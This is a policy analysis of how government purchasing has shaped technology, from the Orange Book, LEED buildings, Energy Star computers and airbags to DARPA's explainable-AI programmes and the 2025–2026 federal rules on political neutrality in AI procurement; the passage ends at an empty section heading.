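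Smith's figures from LOCK also suggest that formal methods need to be used alongside ordinary testing. In a 90-day study of a military mail system built on LOCK, the testing team found far more flaws than the assurance team. The comparison included many flaws unrelated to secrecy, so it does not show that proof was useless for protecting secrecy. Roger Schell, the Center's first deputy director, told Smith that LOCK's developers could not have followed the A1 process correctly, because other A1 projects had produced completely different numbers. Smith rejects this and says Schell had no documents to support it.

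By the late 1990s independent researchers were regularly publishing flaws in commercial software, and Lipner writes that evaluated products fared no better under attack than unevaluated ones. This is strong evidence against the ratings that most products held, but weaker evidence about A1, because there were so few A1 systems to attack.

### The Common Criteria

The Center evaluated only American vendors' products, so other countries set up their own schemes. American companies often had to pay for two evaluations as a result. In 1999 governments agreed on a single international system, the Common Criteria, to replace the Orange Book and its European counterpart. The Common Criteria largely followed the European practice of specifying features and assurance separately.

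At first the new evaluations had many of the old problems, including extensive design documents and frequent disputes over interpretation. They were also expensive. Smith cites a 2006 government report in which an evaluation for mid-level assurance cost $150,000 to $350,000 and took 9 to 25 months. He estimated from reviews in security magazines that only 3% to 6% of security products in 2003 and 2004 had been evaluated.

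The member governments eventually decided that examining products in detail brought no benefit, and chose instead to specify narrow features and test whether they worked. In 2014 the American scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost. Evaluators had moved from examining how a system works inside to checking properties that can be tested. Current American guidance on buying AI similarly favours measurable results.

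### What vendors changed

Lipner finds it hard to see the Orange Book as anything but a failure if it was meant to produce many high-assurance systems. The only one still on sale in 2014 was an updated SCOMP. He also thinks the criteria led researchers into unproductive work, including elaborate work on mandatory security that customers never used. On the whole, he judges that the costs outweighed the benefits.

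Vendors did real engineering research for the higher classes, but much of it was lost when they cancelled the products. The VAX kernel's strict layering, in which each part depends only on the parts below it, may have influenced Windows. Lipner later worked at Microsoft, which restructured Windows in a similar way around the late 2000s. He says he probably pointed the Windows team in that direction, but that they did the work successfully on their own.

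The lower classes have a better record. Most major vendors sought C2 ratings, and the features that C2 required, such as letting users control access to their own files, became common. Whether vendors would have added them anyway is, for Lipner, an open question. Three commercial products with similar controls, including RACF, were already on sale in 1982, which suggests that some customers wanted them before the Orange Book. But Schaefer remembers little pressure from customers in the 1970s.

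The best evidence that the criteria changed a product comes from Neumann, who writes that the move from C1 to C2 pushed IBM to erase deleted data completely. IBM had considered this too slow and had previously only marked the data as deleted. The requirement was specific, evaluators could test it, and a competitor had already met it.

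## Green buildings, low-power computers and airbags: government as a small customer

Computer makers gave up on the higher Orange Book ratings largely because too few customers, in government or outside it, would pay for them. Frontier developers depend on government even less. Agencies account for under 1% of Anthropic's revenue, for example. Yet products that a government asked for have sometimes spread to private customers even when the government's share of the market was modest. Examples are certified green buildings in California, computers that sleep when idle, and cars with driver airbags. The buildings provide the best evidence on how much of the spread the government caused.

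### City halls and private offices

LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design) is a certification scheme for buildings that the nonprofit US Green Building Council started in 1998. A developer registers a project and earns points for its features, and the Council certifies the finished building if it has enough points. By 2008, 33 California cities had adopted green policies that applied to their own buildings but not to private developers. Most of the policies specified LEED. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, measured whether private developers in those cities also registered more buildings.

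The cities with policies were larger, richer and greener than the rest, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Simcoe and Toffel sorted cities into ten bands by population and six by the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough measure of local enthusiasm for the environment. They kept only the combinations of bands that contained cities both with and without a policy. They then weighted the cities without a policy, so that if a combination held two cities with a policy and ten without, each of the ten counted as a fifth of a city. This left 26 cities with policies and 180 for comparison. The two groups were also similar in income, education and votes on environmental ballot measures, which the matching had not used.

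Each year that a policy had been in force was associated with 2.1 more private registrations (95% confidence interval roughly 0.8 to 3.5). Simcoe and Toffel call this a 30% increase, but they divide a yearly effect by an eight-year total. The matched cities averaged 0.9 private registrations a year over those eight years, so the effect is larger than 30% suggests, although registrations were rising fast by the end. The policies also added about 0.56 government registrations a year, so the spillover was surprisingly large, at nearly four extra private registrations for every extra public one.

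When Simcoe and Toffel applied a stricter test, comparing the same cities before and after they adopted a policy, the estimate was still positive but no longer statistically significant. Eighty cities that had no policy but bordered a city with one gained 0.15 more private registrations a year than their own matched controls, and that difference remained significant in the before-and-after comparison. The gain in neighbouring cities is also harder to attribute to faster permitting, because officials in a city with a policy might have sped up permits for green projects there but could not have done so next door.

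Suppliers also responded. Architects, engineers and contractors can take an exam to become LEED Accredited Professionals, and cities with policies gained about nine more of them a year than their controls, though that estimate is significant only at the 10% level. The estimate for neighbouring cities, 0.7 more a year, is statistically stronger, but professionals there were already qualifying faster than in the control cities before the policies took effect. Simcoe and Toffel suggest that public discussion of the coming policies prompted this earlier rise, but some other regional trend could also explain it.

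Simcoe and Toffel favour the explanation that private developers followed the cities because the cities' own projects broke a deadlock, supplying the first clients when developers were waiting for qualified architects and architects were waiting for clients. If the policies had worked by making people aware of LEED, they should have had more effect in greener cities, where more people would want such a building once they knew about it, but they did not. Nor was the effect larger in small markets with little competition, as it should have been if the policies had worked by making existing suppliers cheaper.

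That explanation requires professionals to attract projects and projects to attract professionals. To test the first effect, Simcoe and Toffel used policies in cities 25 to 50 miles away, which should increase the local supply of professionals without otherwise affecting local developers. They estimate that having 2.7 times as many professionals within 25 miles led to 0.56 more private registrations over the whole period. It is debatable whether distant policies affect developers only in this way, because cities 30 miles apart can share newspapers and politics. But professionals did work across such distances, since half of all building sites were more than 28 miles from the office of their architect or contractor. To test the second effect, Simcoe and Toffel used differences in the amount of new construction, and found that each private registration led to about three more professionals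 in the same city.

Governments are not especially small customers for builders, since they account for 26% of American spending on maintenance and repair construction. Simcoe and Toffel warn against extending their findings to markets where the government's share is small. Developers also had a financial reason to follow the government's lead, because certified buildings command rents 3% to 5% higher. The study counted registrations, which are statements of intent, and did not measure how the buildings performed. Some LEED points don't depend on a building's performance, such as those for installing bike racks.

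### A 30-watt limit for computers

The federal government was a much smaller part of the computer market. In 1992 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) created the Energy Star label for computers and monitors that switched to a "sleep" mode of 30 watts or less when idle, about 70% below normal use. Laptops were starting to have this feature because it saved their batteries. One major manufacturer had considered it for desktops, but its marketing department said not to bother, according to ENERGY STAR's *Product Retrospective* (2012). Companies that joined the voluntary programme signed an agreement to improve their products and in return could use the logo (Johnson and Zoi, *Energy Star Computers*, 1992).

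On 21 April 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers, monitors and printers that met the Energy Star requirements. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Requiring Agencies To Purchase Energy Efficient Computer Equipment* (1993), describes the government as the world's largest purchaser of computer equipment. EPA had put federal spending on computer hardware and software at more than $4.1 billion in one year. Even so, Harris and Johnson, in *Potential Energy, Cost, and CO2 Savings from Energy-Efficient Government Purchasing*, estimated that the federal government accounted for only 3% to 5% of national sales of lighting and office equipment. Their estimate, from 2000, is rough because agencies kept few records of what they bought.

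Makers responded quickly. The first qualifying products went on sale in June 1993, according to *Energy Star Computers: Program Directions*, so none was available when Clinton signed the order. By the end of 1994, every major manufacturer had joined, and buyers could choose from more than 2,000 qualifying models, including printers. These counts don't show what share of all models on sale qualified, but they leave little doubt that the products changed, which anyone could check with a power meter.

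Harris, Bartholomew and colleagues give the order most of the credit in *Using Government Purchasing Power to Reduce Equipment Standby Power*. They write that manufacturers paid little attention to the label until Clinton acted, then "scrambled" to qualify so as not to lose federal sales or fall behind with other buyers, whom they expected to follow the government. Two of the paper's authors worked for the federal programme that promotes efficient purchasing, so they are not neutral. The timing also suggests that some companies had started earlier, because two months is very little time to design and ship a new computer. Harris and Johnson saw no credible way to separate the effects of federal purchasing from those of the label. The order very probably sped up adoption, but the label already existed and the technology was already known.

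The change was probably cheap too. The closest cost figure is for a related requirement. In 2001, President Bush ordered agencies to buy devices that draw no more than one watt on standby, where such products were available and cost-effective. Harris and colleagues put the typical cost of low standby power at zero to one dollar per device. Sleep mode needed different engineering, but desktop makers could borrow from laptop designs.

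A low cost makes a small customer much more persuasive. Take a computer that sells for $1,500 with a 20% margin, and suppose that the government buys 4% of the maker's output and that compliance raises the chance of winning those sales by 0.2. These are illustrative figures, apart from the government share. Spread over every computer the maker sells, the expected gain is

0.04 × $1,500 × 0.20 × 0.2 = $2.40 per computer.

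Federal sales alone justify adding a one-dollar feature to every machine, but a five-dollar feature also needs private customers who will pay for it.

Agencies did not need to enforce such rules very strictly for manufacturers to respond. Enforcement of a later efficiency law was poor. When the Alliance to Save Energy examined 164 government solicitations for products the law covered, only 7% appeared fully compliant. Of the 25 procurement officials it interviewed, two knew the requirement in detail and thought they were partly responsible for it. If sellers had expected the same laxity in 1993, the Δp of 0.2 above would be too high. Perhaps they did not expect it, or perhaps the feature was so cheap that weak enforcement hardly mattered.

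The limit changed computers more than it changed how people used them. ENERGY STAR reports that even after a 2007 order directed federal agencies to use power management, only about 25% of office desktops had it switched on, compared with 95% of monitors. Later versions of the specification required makers to ship computers with the power-saving features enabled. A buyer who wants AI agents that stop on command could have the same problem if operators leave the stop control off.

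### Five thousand Ford Tempos

Airbags cost far more to add than sleep modes. In the mid-1980s the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys vehicles for federal agencies, ordered 5,000 1985 Ford Tempos with driver's airbags. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety, expected to pay about $1,050 extra per car, or about $5 million in total, according to *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The Defense Department took another 300 cars, and in 1987 GSA bought 1,500 more for $12 million, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags*.

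The 5,000 cars were about one in 2,000 of the roughly ten million new cars sold nationally each year. Ford was the only company to bid. Several key components came from a 1981 experimental programme, according to *Supplemental Driver Airbag System*, a technical paper on the design. The new work was adapting them to a smaller production car.

GAO expected the purchase to show whether the industry could produce airbags, whether they were reliable and whether drivers would accept them. It did not expect statistically significant evidence on injuries and deaths. *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles* (Roberts, 1989) reports that by March 1989 the federal Tempos had covered an estimated 250 million miles and their airbags had inflated in 126 crashes. The safety agency knew of no airbag that had failed to inflate as designed. One had gone off in a parked, empty Tempo, which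 led to a design change. In a crash with a heavy truck at a closing speed of about 95 miles an hour, the impact destroyed the electrical system before the sensors could trigger the airbag, and the driver died. The agency judged that nobody could have survived the crash and did not count it as an airbag failure.

This is good evidence of reliability, within limits. If each airbag had a chance q of failing when needed, the chance of 126 successes in a row would be (1 − q)¹²⁶, which drops below 5% once q exceeds about 2.3%. So a failure rate much above 2% is unlikely, assuming the agency heard about every failure. The record doesn't show how many injuries the airbags prevented, because Roberts had no matched group of Tempos without them.

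It is hard to credit the purchase with the later spread of airbags because the government was also regulating. On 11 July 1984, before Ford had delivered any of the cars, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole signed a rule requiring driver's airbags or automatic seat belts in all cars by 1989 (Automotive Fleet, *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years*, 2004). The requirement began to phase in with 1987 models. A rule for every car influences manufacturers far more than an order for 5,000, so the rule deserves most of the credit for the industry's investment in automatic protection.

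The rule does not fully explain why carmakers chose airbags, because automatic belts also satisfied it. By 1986, before the phase-in began, Ford was offering airbags as options on the Tempo and the similar Mercury Topaz (Driver, *Saving Face*, 1986). Chrysler made them standard on six car lines in 1988 (Automotive Fleet, 1988). The government order probably led Ford to release its production model sooner. It may also have reassured other companies that airbags worked on ordinary roads, though Chrysler had to satisfy the rule in any case.

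### How a small buyer's requirement reaches everyone else

The simplest route is a single product line. Suppose that a maker sells N units a year to private customers, that the requirement adds c to the cost of each, and that a separate government version would cost F a year to maintain. One version for everybody is cheaper if

N·c < F

Adding a $1 feature to a million computers costs $1 million (N·c), and making a second line of computers could easily cost more. Adding a $1,050 airbag to a million cars costs over $1 billion, so it is not surprising that Ford first sold airbags to fleets and as an option.

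Government requirements for AI models can spread to private customers or stay confined to government accounts. A more reliable base model should spread, as the Chinese face-recognition algorithms did, because training a second model for private customers would be very expensive. A rule that an agent must ask permission before it acts need not spread, because a developer can configure it for government accounts alone at almost no cost. Interpretability could be the hardest case, because c includes any private sales lost if the more interpretable model is less capable.

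A shared label makes it easier for other buyers to adopt the first buyer's requirement. Many states and cities adopted Energy Star as their own requirement, and Harris and Johnson estimate that state and local purchases of energy-related products are perhaps three to five times as large as federal ones. New York City spent $90.8 million on labelled products in the 2002 financial year, according to Harris, Brown and colleagues in *Energy-Efficient Purchasing by State and Local Government*. Its purchasing clerks could rely on the label without understanding power supplies. A label for AI reliability could work similarly if buyers agreed on a test and tied each result to a particular version of a model.

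Government can demonstrate a technology without creating a label or placing a large order. Harris, Brown and colleagues cite airbags and the first Energy Star computers as cases in which early government purchases made a technology look less risky to suppliers and other customers. A veterans' agency that ran a claims model for a year and published every error could do the same for AI, and banks and insurers would probably read the results closely. But the evidence would go out of date much faster than it did for airbags, because AI products change so often.

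Supplier learning, the route best supported by Simcoe and Toffel's evidence, can work even if the government and private customers buy different products. If agencies paid outside firms to examine the internal workings of the models the agencies bought, those firms would train staff and build tools they could also use for a hospital or a bank, even if the developer sold the hospital a different version. That makes supplier learning the most promising route for interpretability. But interpretability specialists have no agreed equivalent of the published standard and exam that California's architects had.

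## DARPA's research programme on explainable AI, 2017 to 2021

Interpretability has no agreed standard or test, but the American military has paid researchers to make AI easier to understand. From 2017 to 2021, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, ran a programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI). It is the clearest past attempt by a national security body to get explanations from machine learning systems.

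DARPA funded research but set no procurement requirement. Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), invited research ideas for scientific review. Some awards could legally be procurement contracts, but the call set no conditions on later military purchases of AI. In the investment inequality, DARPA covered part of C, the cost of the work, but did not change Δp, the improvement in a seller's chance of winning government business.

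### Aims, teams and money

DARPA wanted to help people who have to act on a machine's output. An intelligence analyst, for example, gets alerts from software that searches huge collections of video and text, and many of the alerts are false. An operator of autonomous vehicles has to decide which missions to give them. David Gunning, who managed the programme, and his co-author Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the agency preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" because it wanted explanations that such users would understand. Some teams examined the internal workings of their models, but DARPA also funded methods that ignored those workings.

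The analyst and the operator correspond to the programme's two problem areas, data analytics and autonomy. Data analytics systems had to classify events in images, video or text, while autonomy systems had to learn how to act, usually in a simulator or a game. Five teams worked on data analytics, three on autonomy and three on both. A twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. Universities led seven of the eleven development teams, and none of the eleven was led by one of today's frontier developers.

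DARPA budgeted $17.4 million for XAI in the 2018 financial year and $18.8 million in 2019, and requested $26.1 million for 2020, a total of about $62 million for the programme's middle three years (DARPA 2019). Charles River Analytics, which led one of the teams, valued its four-year contract at close to $8 million. If the other ten development teams received similar amounts, the eleven awards came to nearly $90 million, so the whole programme probably cost between $60 million and $100 million. DARPA was not buying finished AI systems, so XAI has no government share of sales to compare with those for the Orange Book and Apollo.

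DARPA assumed that developers would have to trade accuracy against explainability. Deep neural networks were often the most accurate models and the hardest to explain. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, were easy to explain but less accurate. Gunning and Aha illustrate the trade-off with a graph they call "notional", meaning it shows an expected pattern, not measurements. DARPA planned to fund a variety of techniques so that later developers could choose their own balance. If the assumption is right, requiring explanations will make it harder for developers to compete on accuracy.

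### Three ways to explain a network

The team at Raytheon BBN, part of a large defence contractor, labelled individual neurons in a network with concepts such as "wheel" or "handlebar". Neurons are small units that respond more strongly to some inputs than to others. When the network answered a question about a picture, the software identified the neurons that had most influenced the answer. It turned their labels into a sentence saying, for example, that the object was a bicycle because it had wheels and handlebars, and highlighted the relevant parts of the picture. It could also retrieve similar examples from the training data and explain why it had rejected other answers.

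This is close to interpretability, as long as the labels are right. A neuron labelled "wheel" might also respond to dinner plates, and the sentence would then misdescribe what the network detected.

Charles River Analytics experimented on the network instead. Its software looked for how the network represented a human-defined concept, such as "legs", then ran the network with and without that concept and recorded how the output changed. From many such trials it built a causal model of how each concept affected the output, and turned the model into a short narrative for the user. Suppose a pedestrian detector's confidence falls from 90% to 30% when the software removes the legs, but stays at 90% when it removes the pavement. This is evidence that the legs, not the pavement, caused the detection. The team tried the method on pedestrian detection and on an Atari game.

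A team led by Texas A&M University used "mimic learning", in which a simple model imitates a complicated one. The deep network f makes the predictions, and the simple model g supplies the explanations. In a basic version, training adjusts g to minimise the average of

(f(x) − g(x))²

over many inputs x. The smaller this average, the more closely the simple model reproduces the network's answers.

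Imitating a model from outside works on almost any system, including one whose internal workings the seller keeps secret. But even a close match does not prove that the imitation reaches its outputs in the same way as the original. If poor claimants mostly live in a few postcodes, a simple model that uses income could closely imitate a network that uses postcodes, but its explanations of the network's decisions would be false.

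### Testing explanations on people

Gunning and Aha saw no way to measure an explanation's effectiveness automatically, so the teams had to run experiments with people. The evaluation plan had users perform a task with an explainable system that gave full, partial or no explanations. Another group used a conventional system that could not produce explanations. Comparing the explainable system with and without explanations isolates their effect, and comparing it with the conventional system also shows whether it is less accurate.

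The experimenters asked users how satisfied they were, and tested whether they could predict the system's behaviour in new situations and whether they performed the task better. They also measured "appropriate trust", a user's ability to tell when to rely on the system. If a system is right 80% of the time, a user who accepts every answer is also right 80% of the time. An explanation raises that figure only if it leads her to reject more wrong answers than right ones.

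In the first phase, each team chose its own test problems, so the results were hard to compare across teams. DARPA planned common problems for the second phase.

The Oregon State University team ran some of the most informative studies. *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 124 people watched an AI-controlled tank choose which of four areas to attack in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the tank's choice, then saw what it did. One group also saw saliency maps, which mark where the AI is focusing. Another saw bars that divided the AI's expected score for each action into types of reward. A third saw both, and a fourth saw no explanation.

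At the end, participants wrote down how they thought the AI made decisions, and the researchers scored their accounts. Only the group that had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than the group that had seen none. The reward bars helped people predict the next move more than the saliency maps did, but every group's accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next. The researchers found no evidence that anybody improved with practice.

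The team then changed how people used the explanations by adapting the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the mid-1970s for learning from exercises. Participants watched an AI play a game based on StarCraft II. They wrote what they thought should happen, watched what did happen, and then explained why and what they would change. People who followed this procedure found more of the AI's reasoning flaws than people who had the same explanations without it, and a larger share of the flaws they reported were real. An agency may therefore get little from explanations unless it also trains its staff to question them.

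In the programme's own retrospective, published in 2021, Gunning and three colleagues reported that explanations could improve users' performance and their understanding of the system, and were particularly helpful when the AI was wrong. But the task had to be hard enough for people to need the help, and the effort of working through an explanation could make them perform worse. No single type of explanation suited every user. Psychologists in the field also complained that developers often ignored more than 40 years of research on how people use explanations from computers.

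Explanations can also do harm. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (AIhub, 2023) describes an experiment, apparently unconnected with DARPA's programme, on matching conference papers to reviewers. Most participants who saw text highlighted by popular explanation methods believed the highlights were helpful, but they made significantly worse decisions. The participants stood in for real conference organisers, who might have done better. Even so, an agency that asked its staff only whether they liked the explanations could easily approve a product that made their work worse.

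### Use after the programme

XAI changed what its teams researched because DARPA paid them to work on explainable AI. They produced new methods, published user studies and contributed to a shared software toolkit, which has its own website, XAITK. DARPA intended the toolkit to be refined further and then put to defence or commercial use, according to a copy of its programme page preserved by StratML (2020).

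There is no public evidence that the military used any of this in the field. In May 2022, a year after the programme ended, the Pentagon's operational testing office published a short profile, DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), which covers the programme's aims but mentions no system in service. Classified systems may have used some of the methods, but a success on the scale of the Minuteman electronics would probably have left some public trace.

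The programme also cannot be shown to have influenced the interpretability work of frontier AI companies. Researchers at those companies also match parts of a network to concepts and then alter those parts to see what changes. But Raytheon BBN's team built on a technique published in 2015, two years before XAI began, so the companies could have learned from the same earlier work. DARPA wanted explanations for end users such as analysts and vehicle operators, whereas the main users of interpretability tools at a frontier company are its own developers. Better evidence of influence would be a company's internal plan that cited XAI as a reason to start a project, or a research group that moved from the programme to a company and continued the same work there.

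### The 2026 solicitations

DARPA is again paying for research of this kind. Proposals for CLARA, a programme on high-assurance AI, were due in April 2026. CLARA combines predictive models with rule-based reasoning, for uses such as medical decisions and supply chains, according to *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* in Military & Aerospace Electronics.

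In June 2026, DARPA launched AI Forge with the National Science Foundation and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The programme is closer to the concerns of frontier developers, and funds university research on interpretability, control and robustness against attack. DARPA's report *AI Forge* (2026) sets out the research problems, which eight frontier AI companies and officials from more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies discussed at a workshop in January.

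XAI left several of these problems unsolved. Many methods still show only that a feature mattered, without establishing that it caused the decision. They also don't scale well to larger models, and automated explanations can be fluent but false, which leads people to trust them too much. DARPA now wants testable causal explanations that let operators predict how a model will behave under stress. Any government purchasing preference for interpretable systems would need tests of this sort.

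DARPA argues that industry underfunds such research because it has no immediate commercial payoff, and hopes early results will persuade frontier companies to invest. This fits the earlier guess that K, the gain from private customers, is small for interpretability. But an agency launching a research programme has an incentive to describe the field as neglected, and several frontier companies already fund their own interpretability teams.

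In DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, the agency expected to fund several projects a year, each lasting up to a year and costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first-round limit was $1.5 million per project, excluding computing, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the website of the forum that runs the programme. Ten projects at that limit would cost $15 million, less than XAI's budget for 2018 alone. In August 2026 the forum listed 129 participating institutions, and its sponsors included IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, but no projects had started. By November the forum had added assurance as a fourth research area for the second round, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*.

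Anthropic was spending $107 million a day on computing and infrastructure. At that rate, it spent the equivalent of the $1.5 million for an AI Forge project in about 20 minutes, and of the $62 million for three years of XAI in about 14 hours. These comparisons exaggerate the gap, because most of Anthropic's computing is unrelated to interpretability. Frontier companies do not generally publish what they spend on interpretability alone, so we cannot tell whether DARPA's contribution is large or small beside theirs.

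AI Forge could still influence developers through its results. DARPA wants universities to release their work under permissive open-source licences, so any company could use a good method for free. But companies have little financial reason to fund the research themselves. On the AI Forge web page, DARPA offers them greater "national security credibility" and help from university researchers. It does not offer a later production order, which seems to be what led the contractors that Belenzon and Cioaca studied to spend their own money on research. Adopting an AI Forge method will not improve a developer's chance of selling to the Pentagon unless the officials who buy its models start asking for such methods.

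## Political neutrality requirements for language models, 2025 and 2026

Since December 2025, federal agencies have had to require political neutrality in the language models they buy, though the main federal rules on buying AI do not require interpretability. The neutrality requirement is close to a direct test of whether federal purchasing can change frontier models, because it applies to a model's answers and agencies often buy the same models as other customers.

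### The order of July 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It directs agencies to buy only large language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars a model from manipulating its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

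That last exception makes the order milder than its title suggests. Trump told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to let vendors meet the duty to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing documents, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives its model) or evaluation results. A developer could arguably comply by describing its model's slant instead of removing it. But if an agency ends a contract for noncompliance that the vendor has not fixed in a reasonable time, the vendor must pay the cost of removing the system.

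### What OMB asked vendors to hand over

OMB's guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or memo M-26-04, was due on 20 November and came out on 11 December. It covers every language model an agency buys, except in national security systems, where OMB only encourages agencies to follow it. Each solicitation must ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy; a "model card" or similar summary of the model's training, risks and test scores; guides for users; and a way for users to report biased outputs, which can be a general email inbox.

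Leading developers were already publishing most of this. An agency that wants more can ask for the system prompt, an account of any training that affects accuracy, or the results of the vendor's own bias tests. But OMB doesn't specify a test that agencies must run or a score that a model must reach. In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

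A developer that has done nothing about bias can supply the minimum documents as easily as one that has worked on it for years. Δp, the change in a seller's chance of winning from working on bias, is therefore close to zero.

OMB tells agencies to label the neutrality requirements "material" to eligibility and payment. *Flag On The Field*, a guide for contractors by the law firm McCarter & English, warns that sellers who do not comply may face claims under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages from companies that knowingly make false claims for payment. However, a vendor that provides an accurate model card has not made a false statement, even if the card describes a biased model.

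The memo lapses after two years, in December 2027, unless OMB's director extends it.

### From the first draft to the final clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, had to turn the principles into contract language. In March 2026, it published its first draft of clause 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The draft repeated the order's neutrality wording, including the reference to DEI, but required only "commercial efforts" to comply. It was much stricter than M-26-04 about testing, because it let the government run its own automated benchmarks on the working system at any time without having to show the benchmarks to the contractor.

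Contractors objected to the clause, and GSA left it out of its next round of contract updates, as GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* reported. GSA issued a second draft on 17 June, which Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compares with the first. After receiving more than 75 further comments, GSA released the final text at the end of September, and it took effect on 19 October. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", a departure from its own regulations that serves as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking.

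| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Names DEI as a dogma and bars partisan judgments | Drops DEI but keeps the unbiased AI principles | Requires "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Showing how an output was produced | Requires summaries of intermediate steps, with sources | Requires some disclosure of intermediate steps but protects trade secrets | Requires documents and testing methods on request |
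| Open and foreign models | Bans all foreign AI components | Prefers American-run models and puts duties on model developers | Ties duties to government data, with exceptions for fully open models |

The final wording on neutrality is mostly about accuracy. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the requirement that contractors use reasonable efforts to make the model prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". The wording no longer includes the ban on partisan judgments. Some of the original purpose remains, because contractors must still provide documents about the unbiased AI principles on request, and the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content".

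### How the clause works in a purchase

Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs buys a claims assistant through a GSA contract. The seller is a software integrator that built the assistant on a frontier developer's model and sends claims to that developer's servers.

The clause applies if a language model is a material feature of the product and government data goes into it or comes out of it. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists chatbots, agents and AI-enabled document tools among the products covered. The clause does not apply to a model that the integrator uses only inside its own business.

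The integrator is the prime contractor, so it is responsible for compliance. It must pass the clause down to subcontractors that handle government data and design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the model, including the frontier developer in this example. The integrator must use its "best efforts" to vet these companies, and it shows compliance by providing their attestations and records of its own checks. If it finds a material violation of the clause, it has 72 hours to tell the contracting officer. The clause also overrides any conflicting terms of service, including terms that a user accepts by clicking a button.

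The contractor must meet a separate seven-day deadline for reporting any change to the model that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes outputs less truthful. This is one of the more useful provisions for safety, though it relies on the contractor to notice the change and judge whether it is material.

The department can suspend the assistant at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. If the department ends the order for cause, the contractor is liable for removal costs only up to 25% of the order's value, or $500,000 on a $2 million order.

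### Who can promise that a model is neutral

Many of the objections came from companies that sell software built on other companies' models. Palantir, a data-analysis company that works extensively for government, asked GSA to withdraw the rule and called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for everything a third party's AI does, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents companies that sell commercial products through GSA, similarly said in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that its members could not guarantee the neutrality of a model they had not trained.

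These companies wanted lighter obligations, but they identified a real weakness in the requirement. Integrators cannot retrain a frontier model, even if they depend heavily on government sales, and the developer that can retrain it may earn very little from government. OMB acknowledges the problem in M-26-04, which tells agencies that what they can learn through a reseller depends on the developer's willingness to collaborate.

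The June draft passed duties to a model's developer, even one that had only published the model online and had no contact with the government. Nvidia argued that such developers could not comply, so the rule would exclude their models from government work. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called these duties unworkable. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) asked GSA to exempt developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

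GSA accepted much of this. A company now counts as a subcontractor only if it handles government data, so the clause generally does not cover the publisher of a downloaded model. Contractors also do not have to pass on the foreign-control rules to developers of fully open models, who publish their code and training data as well as their weights. Open-weight models do not get this exception. The distinction makes sense for safety, because outsiders can examine training data for deliberate manipulation, which is much harder to detect in the weights alone.

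### The duty to show intermediate steps

GSA's March draft came closer to requiring interpretability than anything in OMB's memos. It required systems that used reasoning, retrieval or agents to summarise the steps between the input and the output, explain why one model was used for a task rather than another, and link to their sources, with relevant excerpts.

Some of this would help the veterans' department. A caseworker could follow a link to the medical record behind a recommendation and see whether the record supported it. But the summaries would provide explainability rather than interpretability, because the draft did not require anyone to check them against the computation that produced the answer.

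The Coalition complained in August that contractors could not compel developers to disclose intermediate steps in as much detail as the June draft required. Will does not mention this disclosure requirement in his account of the October changes, so it is unclear how much of it GSA kept.

### Templates from the Pentagon

In January 2026 the Pentagon seemed ready to go further than the civilian agencies. Its new AI strategy, according to McCarter & English, gave its chief digital and AI office 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity", which were to become a primary procurement criterion. (The same strategy called for "any lawful use" terms, the subject of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.) A benchmark that helps decide which bidder wins would raise Δp above zero, even for a modest contract.

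The guidance that followed on 20 October was less strict. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates: one to help officials choose which disclosures to request, one with wording for solicitations, and one with wording for contracts. John Tenaglia, who issued them, wrote that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory, but he let each part of the department adapt the language to its own purchases. Harper describes no benchmark or minimum score. The templates came seven months after OMB's deadline for agencies to update their procurement policies.

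### The developers' own tests

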